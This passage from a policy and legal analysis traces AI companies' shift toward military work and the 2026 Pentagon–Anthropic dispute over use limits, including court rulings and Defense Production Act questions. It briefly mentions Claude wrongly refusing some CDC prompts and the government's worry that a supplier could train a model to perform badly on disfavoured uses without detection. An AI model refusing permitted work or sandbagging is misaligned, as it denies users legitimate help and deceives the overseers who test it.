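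These cases differ most clearly in whether the company had to hand over something that already existed or make something new. Courts routinely order people to produce records, and Yahoo and Lavabit already had what the government wanted. Apple would have had to make its engineers build a product it opposed, so prosecutors had to rely on a broad reading of a law from 1789. An AI developer ordered to retrain a model without its safeguards could make much the same objection. The objection is weaker where a legislature has expressly allowed such orders, as the British Parliament has for encryption, and Apple's case in 2027 should show how far that power extends.

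## AI developers take up national security work, 2018 to 2025

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's first major attempt to get AI from technology companies. The military had 1,100 drones recording more images than its analysts could study, and Google was to supply software that recognized objects in the images. According to The Intercept (2018), the military wanted the software partly to improve the targeting of air strikes against the Islamic State.

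Google willingly competed for work on Maven, the Pentagon's drone AI programme. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes emails describing a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights" for the work. Google's sales team expected $15 million over 18 months and thought the programme's budget would grow to $250 million a year. They also linked Maven to a coming cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud, which one executive called "priceless". Google worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases without Google's consent.

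Google's work on Maven became public in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. The letter, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, asked Google to cancel Maven and promise never to build warfare technology. Besides making a moral argument, it warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, had told staff the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Fortune (2018) reported that on 1 June she told them it would end in March 2019 and "there will be no follow-on to Maven".

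Days later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with anything "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". They also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the same document, Google promised more work with the armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, chief executive Sundar Pichai did not say how anyone would hold Google to the principles.

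Google withdrew under pressure from its own staff. The Pentagon did not press it to stay, so the withdrawal shows little about what a company can refuse under state pressure. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Google's decision fits Leung's expectation that a firm will turn the state down when public anger would hurt it more than the contract would help it.

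### How the policies changed

OpenAI's usage policies once banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. On 10 January 2024, the company replaced this with a rule against using its service "to harm yourself or others". The new rule still listed developing or using weapons as an example but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept revealed it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

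OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson told Army Technology that the old wording of its policy left it unclear whether such work was allowed. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved that ambiguity. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy put flexibility and compliance with the law ahead of a clear prohibition.

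Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions into government contracts. In June 2024 it said that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. The company's bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons still applied. On 7 November Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude in a classified computing environment.

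These exceptions are hard for outsiders to follow. Anthropic's policy lets it tailor its limits to a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* notes that nothing requires the company to disclose what it has agreed. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October that Anthropic planned further changes that would let customers such as the Pentagon carry out cyber operations with Claude, with a human in the loop. They had previously used it only for tasks such as analysing threats.

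Meta had also made an exception, three days before the Palantir announcement. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. One partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reported that Meta gave similar access to governments and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ban still applied to other users, though Meta could do little to enforce it after publishing the weights. heise online's *Metas Llama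 is used for military purposes* reported that Reuters had found that researchers close to the Chinese military had built a chatbot on an older Llama model.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. Google's *Responsible AI* replaced them with a commitment to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to checking whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. The 2018 wording had ruled out weapons however useful they might be, but Google could now weigh a weapon's benefits against its risks and decide to build it.

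None of the four companies made these changes under a known legal order or a public threat.

### The agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, though the government might spend less. The companies were to develop AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for uses ranging from combat and intelligence to office administration.

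OpenAI had made its agreement with the Pentagon public a month earlier. The company emphasized health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence, while the Pentagon's notice, quoted by DefenseScoop, mentioned "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

OpenAI also said that every use had to comply with its policies, which still barred customers from developing weapons. Anthropic presented its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude suited sensitive national security work. So in the summer of 2025, the Pentagon was still willing to sign with developers that openly kept limits on use. The four agreements also gave it several possible suppliers, though Claude was already used in work on its classified networks.

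### Companies present themselves as national assets

Meanwhile, developers had been telling the government that the country needed them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that companies and officials use rivalry with China to make regulation look unpatriotic. One of its examples, from before the current AI boom, is Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing. The notes described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

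In March 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic responded to the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, also partly on security grounds. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to move overseas if the country did not meet their energy needs.

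Abiri is arguing for stronger regulation and picks his quotations accordingly. In the same submissions, Anthropic and OpenAI also asked for closer government involvement, which complicates his account. By his own description, their proposals included a federal capacity to test powerful models quickly and the sharing of classified intelligence about threats. The security argument also did not always succeed. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it did not become law.

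Companies have continued to argue this way. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that opposed sweeping restrictions on techniques used to develop AI and said that open-weight models could extend American technological leadership.

A developer that tells officials national security depends on its success may win lighter rules or more electricity, but it can also weaken its position in a later dispute. The claim gives officials a reason to ask why the company should decide how the armed forces use its models.

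### Why the companies changed course

Commercial interest is the simplest explanation for the reversals. In *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, Palazzolo saw OpenAI's change as a way into the lucrative defence market. The sums alone do not look decisive. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $10 billion in June 2025, so the full $200 million would add only 2% even if the Pentagon spent it in one year. Companies may still accept small contracts because they expect larger ones, as Google did with Maven. Direct sales explain less about Meta, which gave its models away. But Meta had a commercial interest in making Llama a worldwide standard and in keeping US officials supportive of open-weight models.

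The companies say that democracies need the technology. OpenAI (2024) made this argument in October, and Google wrote in February 2025 that "democracies should lead in AI development". These statements are weak evidence that the companies believe this, since a company that only wanted the contracts would say the same thing. Democracies also had rivals in 2018, so the belief alone doesn't explain why the companies took up this work later. The companies can reasonably answer that language models in 2024 could do far more than the image recognition software of 2018, so withholding them mattered more. A source told Axios that Anthropic had spent months considering how its policies should change as models became more capable and reliable.

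The third possibility is that companies expected pressure and moved first. On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum intended to "galvanize" federal adoption of AI for national security, as Miller and Lennett (2024) reported. OpenAI published its statement on national security the same day. Meta's announcement came 11 days after the memorandum, and Anthropic's with Palantir came 14 days after it. Google dropped its pledge 15 days after Donald Trump returned to office. But OpenAI had changed its policy nine months before the memorandum, and Anthropic had announced its first exceptions in June 2024. The memorandum also promised AI companies more government business, so a company that responded to it may have been pursuing sales rather than anticipating pressure.

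Meta had a more specific reason to worry about officials. The report that Chinese military researchers had used Llama gave critics of open-weight models an argument for restricting them, and supplying the US armed forces helped Meta answer those critics. But Meta probably needed more than the few days between the report and its announcement to arrange partnerships with 14 companies.

The three explanations lead to different predictions:

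- **Commercial interest.** A company would drop a limit when the expected business exceeded the likely cost in lost staff and customers. It would care little whether the buyer was a democracy.
- **Belief in democratic defence.** It would help democratic governments even when the work paid badly, refuse profitable work for authoritarian ones, and keep the limits it thought democracy required even if they cost it money.
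- **Anticipated pressure.** It would change its policies after signals from officials, including policies that affected no likely contract. Its internal discussions would be about penalties and regulation.

Dated internal documents would be the best evidence of the companies' motives. The Maven emails are such documents, but sales staff wrote them about a contract they had just won, so they support the commercial explanation for 2017 and reveal little about why Google's leaders dropped the pledge in 2025. The public record of the later changes is mostly company statements and suggestive timing. Anthropic's conduct is some evidence of sincere belief, because in 2026 it wanted to keep serving the Pentagon but refused to give up its two remaining use limits, even under threat. However, a reputation for keeping such limits also has commercial value.

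Commercial interest probably explains most of the reversals, and the belief about democracies made them easier for leaders and staff to accept. Staff resistance also seems to have become less of an obstacle. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that Google employees had limited leverage over a new Pentagon AI contract. Anticipated pressure has the least direct evidence, but this is to be expected, since a company that gives way early is never threatened.

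### The ethical case for serving an elected government

A company can have moral reasons to accept military work, although critics often treat refusal as the ethical choice and acceptance as the commercial one. A country has to decide how to defend itself, and voters can remove a government that decides badly but not a company's chief executive. A developer that withholds an important capability is in effect making defence policy for people who never chose it. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles for national security work that it "is not elected".

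Refusal can also do harm, because a developer that stays out leaves democracies less able to respond if authoritarian states use AI to spy on or attack their neighbours. Anthropic used this reasoning when it signed its Pentagon agreement, saying that democracies had to maintain their technological lead to protect against authoritarian misuse. Clegg also wrote that Meta owed part of its success to American democratic values and wanted to support the country's security in return.

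The Google employees had answered part of this argument in 2018, when they wrote that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". Elected governments also break the law or act in ways that voters would reject if they knew. Under elected presidents, the NSA searched telegrams for the names of antiwar activists, and secrecy kept voters from judging the programme for decades.

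The democratic argument therefore supports working with the armed forces more strongly than it supports accepting every use they want. Winning an election does not entitle a government to buy from every company on any terms. Where the legislature has left suppliers free to set conditions, a company that sets them is also acting within the democratic rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) takes a similar middle position, holding that democracies should be able to use AI to protect people but that its use must reinforce democratic accountability.

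## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use limits, 2025 to 2026

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to remove all its use limits and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

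The most detailed account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). She ruled mostly for Anthropic but relied largely on facts that neither side disputed.

### Two limits in a contract

The Pentagon had accepted both limits for more than a year. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a copy of an earlier decision by Lin. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then signed the July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

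On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to put any-lawful-use language into every contract for AI services, which made the demand a general policy. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had already been negotiating since early December, and they exchanged draft clauses by email until 4 March.

Amodei gave different reasons for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could resolve the concern about weapons, but the concern about surveillance would probably also require new legislation. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, also told an appeals court that existing law was inadequate,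 given how much data the government already collects (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Changing the model meant training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. If Anthropic found out that the Pentagon had broken the terms, it could complain, sue or decline to supply the next version.

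The government later cited two incidents as grounds for distrust. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Later, in a conversation with a software contractor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show what the concern was. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

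Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. This is the government's best evidence that the company wanted a say in operations, since a commander in combat may have no time to call a supplier. But requiring the Pentagon to ask for an exception still gave Anthropic no way to stop an operation.

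### The ultimatum and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors and none would ever have a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

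Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the access requested.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as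 writing advertisements.

The agencies moved quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service, the personnel office blocked it, and the Treasury announced it was ending all use of Claude. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders.

Michael finished the written justification afterwards, on 2 March. In a four-page memorandum, he argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Yet the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's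 products.

### Two supply chain laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, because it worried that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018) and gives a similar power to the head of any executive agency.

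| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Mainly the Secretary of Defense | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Much the same, plus extracting data or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
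| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

Both laws let an agency exclude a supplier without the usual procedures for barring a contractor, but they require other steps. Under section 3252, the Secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Under section 4713, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, an agency head needs a joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs. The agency must also give notice before it acts, unless it has an urgent national security reason.

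Neither law lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. Just Security, a legal journal, pointed this out when Hegseth made his announcement, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported that part of the announcement.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the presidential order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and in August she ruled them illegal. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had gone much further.

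Lin's first ground was retaliation for speech. A company making this claim must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin held that Anthropic's public argument about the limits of military AI was protected even though it grew out of a contract negotiation. She found the motive in officials' statements, such as Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance" and Michael's complaint about the press.

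The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the limits had been in place for two years without any recorded concern about the supply chain. Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a buyer. Lin thought that rule did not apply to penalties that reached so far beyond the government's own contracts, and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

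Lin's second ground was due process. Because the label damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, the government should have given the company notice and a chance to reply, unless there was an emergency. Lin relied partly on an 18 August decision by the appeals court in Washington, which had required such notice for Hesai, a company on a US list of Chinese military companies. In Anthropic's case, notice could have corrected a basic error. Michael told the court on 17 March that the company might shut off Claude during an operation, but in his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates.

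Lin also held that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because she read it as covering covert sabotage and Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's rules also required its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael had done so instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

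Anthropic lost one of its main claims, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. A president can therefore probably tell agencies to change suppliers, unless the order is a punishment for speech.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block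 US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. Anthropic had argued that section 4713 was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority held that it requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. They considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier that openly forbids a use, and is willing and able to enforce the ban, can present a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

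The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, as indicated in the heading of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, concluding from its wording and history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and with subversion "carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable would be "a certainty" rather than just a risk.

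Henderson's reading is more natural. Most people would not use the word "manipulation" for a licence condition that both sides have read, and the phrase "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. The majority's reading has some support in the text, since "maliciously" applies to only one item in that list. But the majority's definition could cover many ordinary software licences, leaving the Pentagon to decide which restrictions are unreasonable.

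### Why the two courts differed

The courts disagreed partly because Lin was interpreting the phrase "an adversary" and the D.C. Circuit was interpreting "any person." Lin could say that a stubborn American supplier was not an adversary, but the D.C. Circuit could not rely on that distinction. The courts were also judging different acts. Lin reviewed the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

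They disagreed most directly about what had caused the penalties, and the order of events favours the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth threatened on 24 February to impose the designation if Anthropic rejected a clause, two days before Amodei's public refusal. In the order of 8 April, which Henderson joined, the judges had already described the refusal as the impetus, according to *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). However, Amodei had been discussing the dispute in essays and interviews since January, so the threat itself may have been partly a reaction to that publicity.

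The refusal does not explain why the penalties went so far. Fear of a flaw in military software is no reason to stop a housing finance agency from using Claude, and even less reason to stop a boot maker. Lin's conclusion that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic explains the reach of the penalties much better. Both courts could therefore be right about the acts they reviewed, if a contract dispute led to the narrow exclusion and anger led to the other penalties.

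The First Amendment may help another supplier that criticizes the government, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling the Pentagon can exclude a supplier that keeps its use limits and says nothing in public.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The panel delayed the effect of its decision, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but this gave Anthropic little relief because the court had never suspended the designation.

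### A veto over lawful operations

The Pentagon's case, which does not depend on Anthropic being malicious, is that Congress, the courts and the military chain of command decide what the armed forces may do, and that they answer to the public in ways a software company does not. If every supplier could add its own rules, a commander would have to obey the law of war, the Pentagon's policies and private licences that might conflict.

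Suppose a warship's crew uses software built on Claude to track small boats. A dozen boats attack at once, and the quickest defence is to let the software choose the targets and fire. The captain knows that the licence forbids lethal autonomous warfare, but may not know whether that covers a sailor pressing one button to approve all twelve shots. The captain has seconds to decide, and hesitating could cost lives. Good drafting could settle this example in advance, but not every situation that will arise in a war.

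Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the mission depends on.

Trust is also a problem. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Nobody can reliably predict a model's behavior by reading its weights. A supplier that strongly opposes some uses could train its next model to perform badly at them, and testing might not reveal it.

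This last argument is weaker than the government needed. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against the company depended on motive. But Anthropic had stated its objections openly and offered to help with its own replacement, whereas a company planning sabotage would have had more reason to sign the clause.

The argument about operations is stronger, and it justifies the Pentagon's refusal to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. It also justifies keeping Claude out of weapons software that contractors supply, because the same limits would apply there.

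### Walking away without punishing

Anthropic's side accepts nearly all of that. A buyer may reject a seller's terms and go elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Anthropic's side objects that the government then told agencies with no military role to stop using Claude, threatened companies that bought it for their own purposes, and gave an American firm a label designed for saboteurs.

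Such penalties also affect companies outside the dispute. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's risks. The people who understand a model best will tell the Pentagon about fewer of its faults if they expect to lose customers for doing so.

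The government replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not cover cases where Anthropic is a subcontractor. The Pentagon can end its own agreement with Anthropic and still find Claude in a product it buys from another company. Lin thought existing rules could handle this, and cited one that bars many subcontracts with firms the government has suspended or debarred. That rule is only a partial answer, because the Pentagon would first have to suspend or debar Anthropic, and off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt. A clause in new contracts forbidding Claude in particular systems would be more direct, and would not require anyone to call Anthropic a security threat.

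The government's later conduct also counts against the label. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, its new model, and met senior White House staff to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act, the email of 4 March and the talks about Mythos were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. These events fit a government that needed the company's products but disliked its terms.

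### Could the Defense Production Act have removed the limits?

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, so no court has ruled on whether the Act can override a use limit. The answer probably depends on whether the limit is in the contract or in the model.

The contract would have been easier for the Pentagon to target. The Pentagon already had Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and could have placed a priority order for the same model without the two limits. Anthropic would have had to change some wording but not build anything. Anthropic could have replied that the Act governs who gets a product first, not what the buyer may do with it. It could also have argued that the two limits were part of its regular terms of sale, since every version of its terms for the Pentagon had included them.

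The government could have pointed out that the responsible department can override an objection based on terms of sale, and that Anthropic had already relaxed many of its other limits for government customers, which made its terms look negotiable. A court could reasonably have decided either way.

Such an order would have achieved less than it seems, because the Pentagon could break the limits on an installed model without Anthropic's help. Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with it. The Pentagon still needed protection from a claim for breach of contract and a reliable supply of future models.

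An order to retrain Claude would have been much harder for the government to defend. Anthropic trains its models to follow certain values, and some of that training remains in Claude Gov. A version without that training would have been a new product, so Anthropic could have refused the order on the grounds that it did not supply such a product. It could also have argued, as Apple did in 2016, that the government was forcing its engineers to create and endorse a product they opposed.

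The government might then have tried to use the Act's allocation power, but directing a company's research staff would have required a very broad reading of that power. The Act no longer lets a president requisition property, and Youngstown suggests that courts would want clear authority from Congress before allowing something close to a seizure.

Compulsion would also have made the Pentagon's worry worse. Michael feared that an unwilling supplier might hide a flaw in a new model, and few suppliers would be less willing than a company retraining its model under threat of prosecution.

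### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it still ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. It planned to protect these limits by running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its safety software and involving its security-cleared staff. A few days later, after criticism, it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

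In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". He had reason to be critical, since he was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, but the contract wording that OpenAI published did leave room for doubt. It barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so this was a weaker limit on weapons than the fixed one Anthropic wanted. OpenAI's technical controls could matter more, because a company that runs the model itself can notice a forbidden use and refuse it. OpenAI therefore claimed more practical power over military use than Anthropic had had, while conceding the principle that Hegseth cared about.

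xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February, according to Axios, and is not known to have announced comparable limits. Google followed in April with a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the agreement said the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Such wording states what the company intends without letting it insist.

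Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. But once their employers had signed with the Pentagon, it had other frontier models available on terms it liked, and much less reason to compromise with Anthropic.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that, by its early estimates, the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about the dispute. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

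These were forecasts by a company seeking an injunction, and the worst of them did not come true. The government pointed to news stories from April and June about Anthropic's growing revenue. Lin gave the stories little weight because by then she had blocked most of the penalties. That is a fair point about the government-wide ban and the threat to contractors. But the D.C. Circuit had left the section 4713 designation in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could survive exclusion from Pentagon work alone.

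The company's later accounts strengthen that impression. Fortune reported in November that a securities filing put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement equals about 1.2% of that quarter's revenue. The filing does not show separately how much business Anthropic lost because of the dispute, and nobody can say how much faster it would have grown otherwise.

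Anthropic kept the two limits in its usage policy that the Pentagon asked it to remove, but it loosened a different safety policy during the dispute. On 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if its protections fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version no longer committed it to pause unilaterally, and the company argued that stopping alone while competitors continued might not make the world safer. The timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon prompted the change, because a revision on that scale probably takes months to prepare and Lin's account of the negotiations contains no sign that the Pentagon asked for it.

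## Government control over model releases, 2025 to July 2026

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow more uses of its models, other parts of the government came to think the company was releasing them too freely. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's two most capable models out of use worldwide for 18 days.

### From a published rule to voluntary review

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that put the weights of some advanced models under export control for the first time. The rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, in the training data, so a model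 with a trillion parameters would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The rule applied to copies of the weights and would not have stopped foreign customers from using a model on the developer's own servers.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to JD Supra. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". The Commerce Department kept the powers behind the rule, which come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

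No rule specific to models yet existed in April 2026, when Anthropic held Mythos back from general release. The White House then drafted an order on reviewing models before release. It postponed the 21 May signing ceremony over worries about American competitiveness and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

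President Trump signed the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

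The order did not require developers to take part in the review, and it stated that its section on model releases did not authorize mandatory licensing or "preclearance". But that disclaimer covered only the one section, and a later clause preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws. A developer could therefore skip the review without violating the order, and Commerce could still use export law against its model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the arrangement "voluntary in form" but noted how extensive a review process it set up.

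### The order of 12 June

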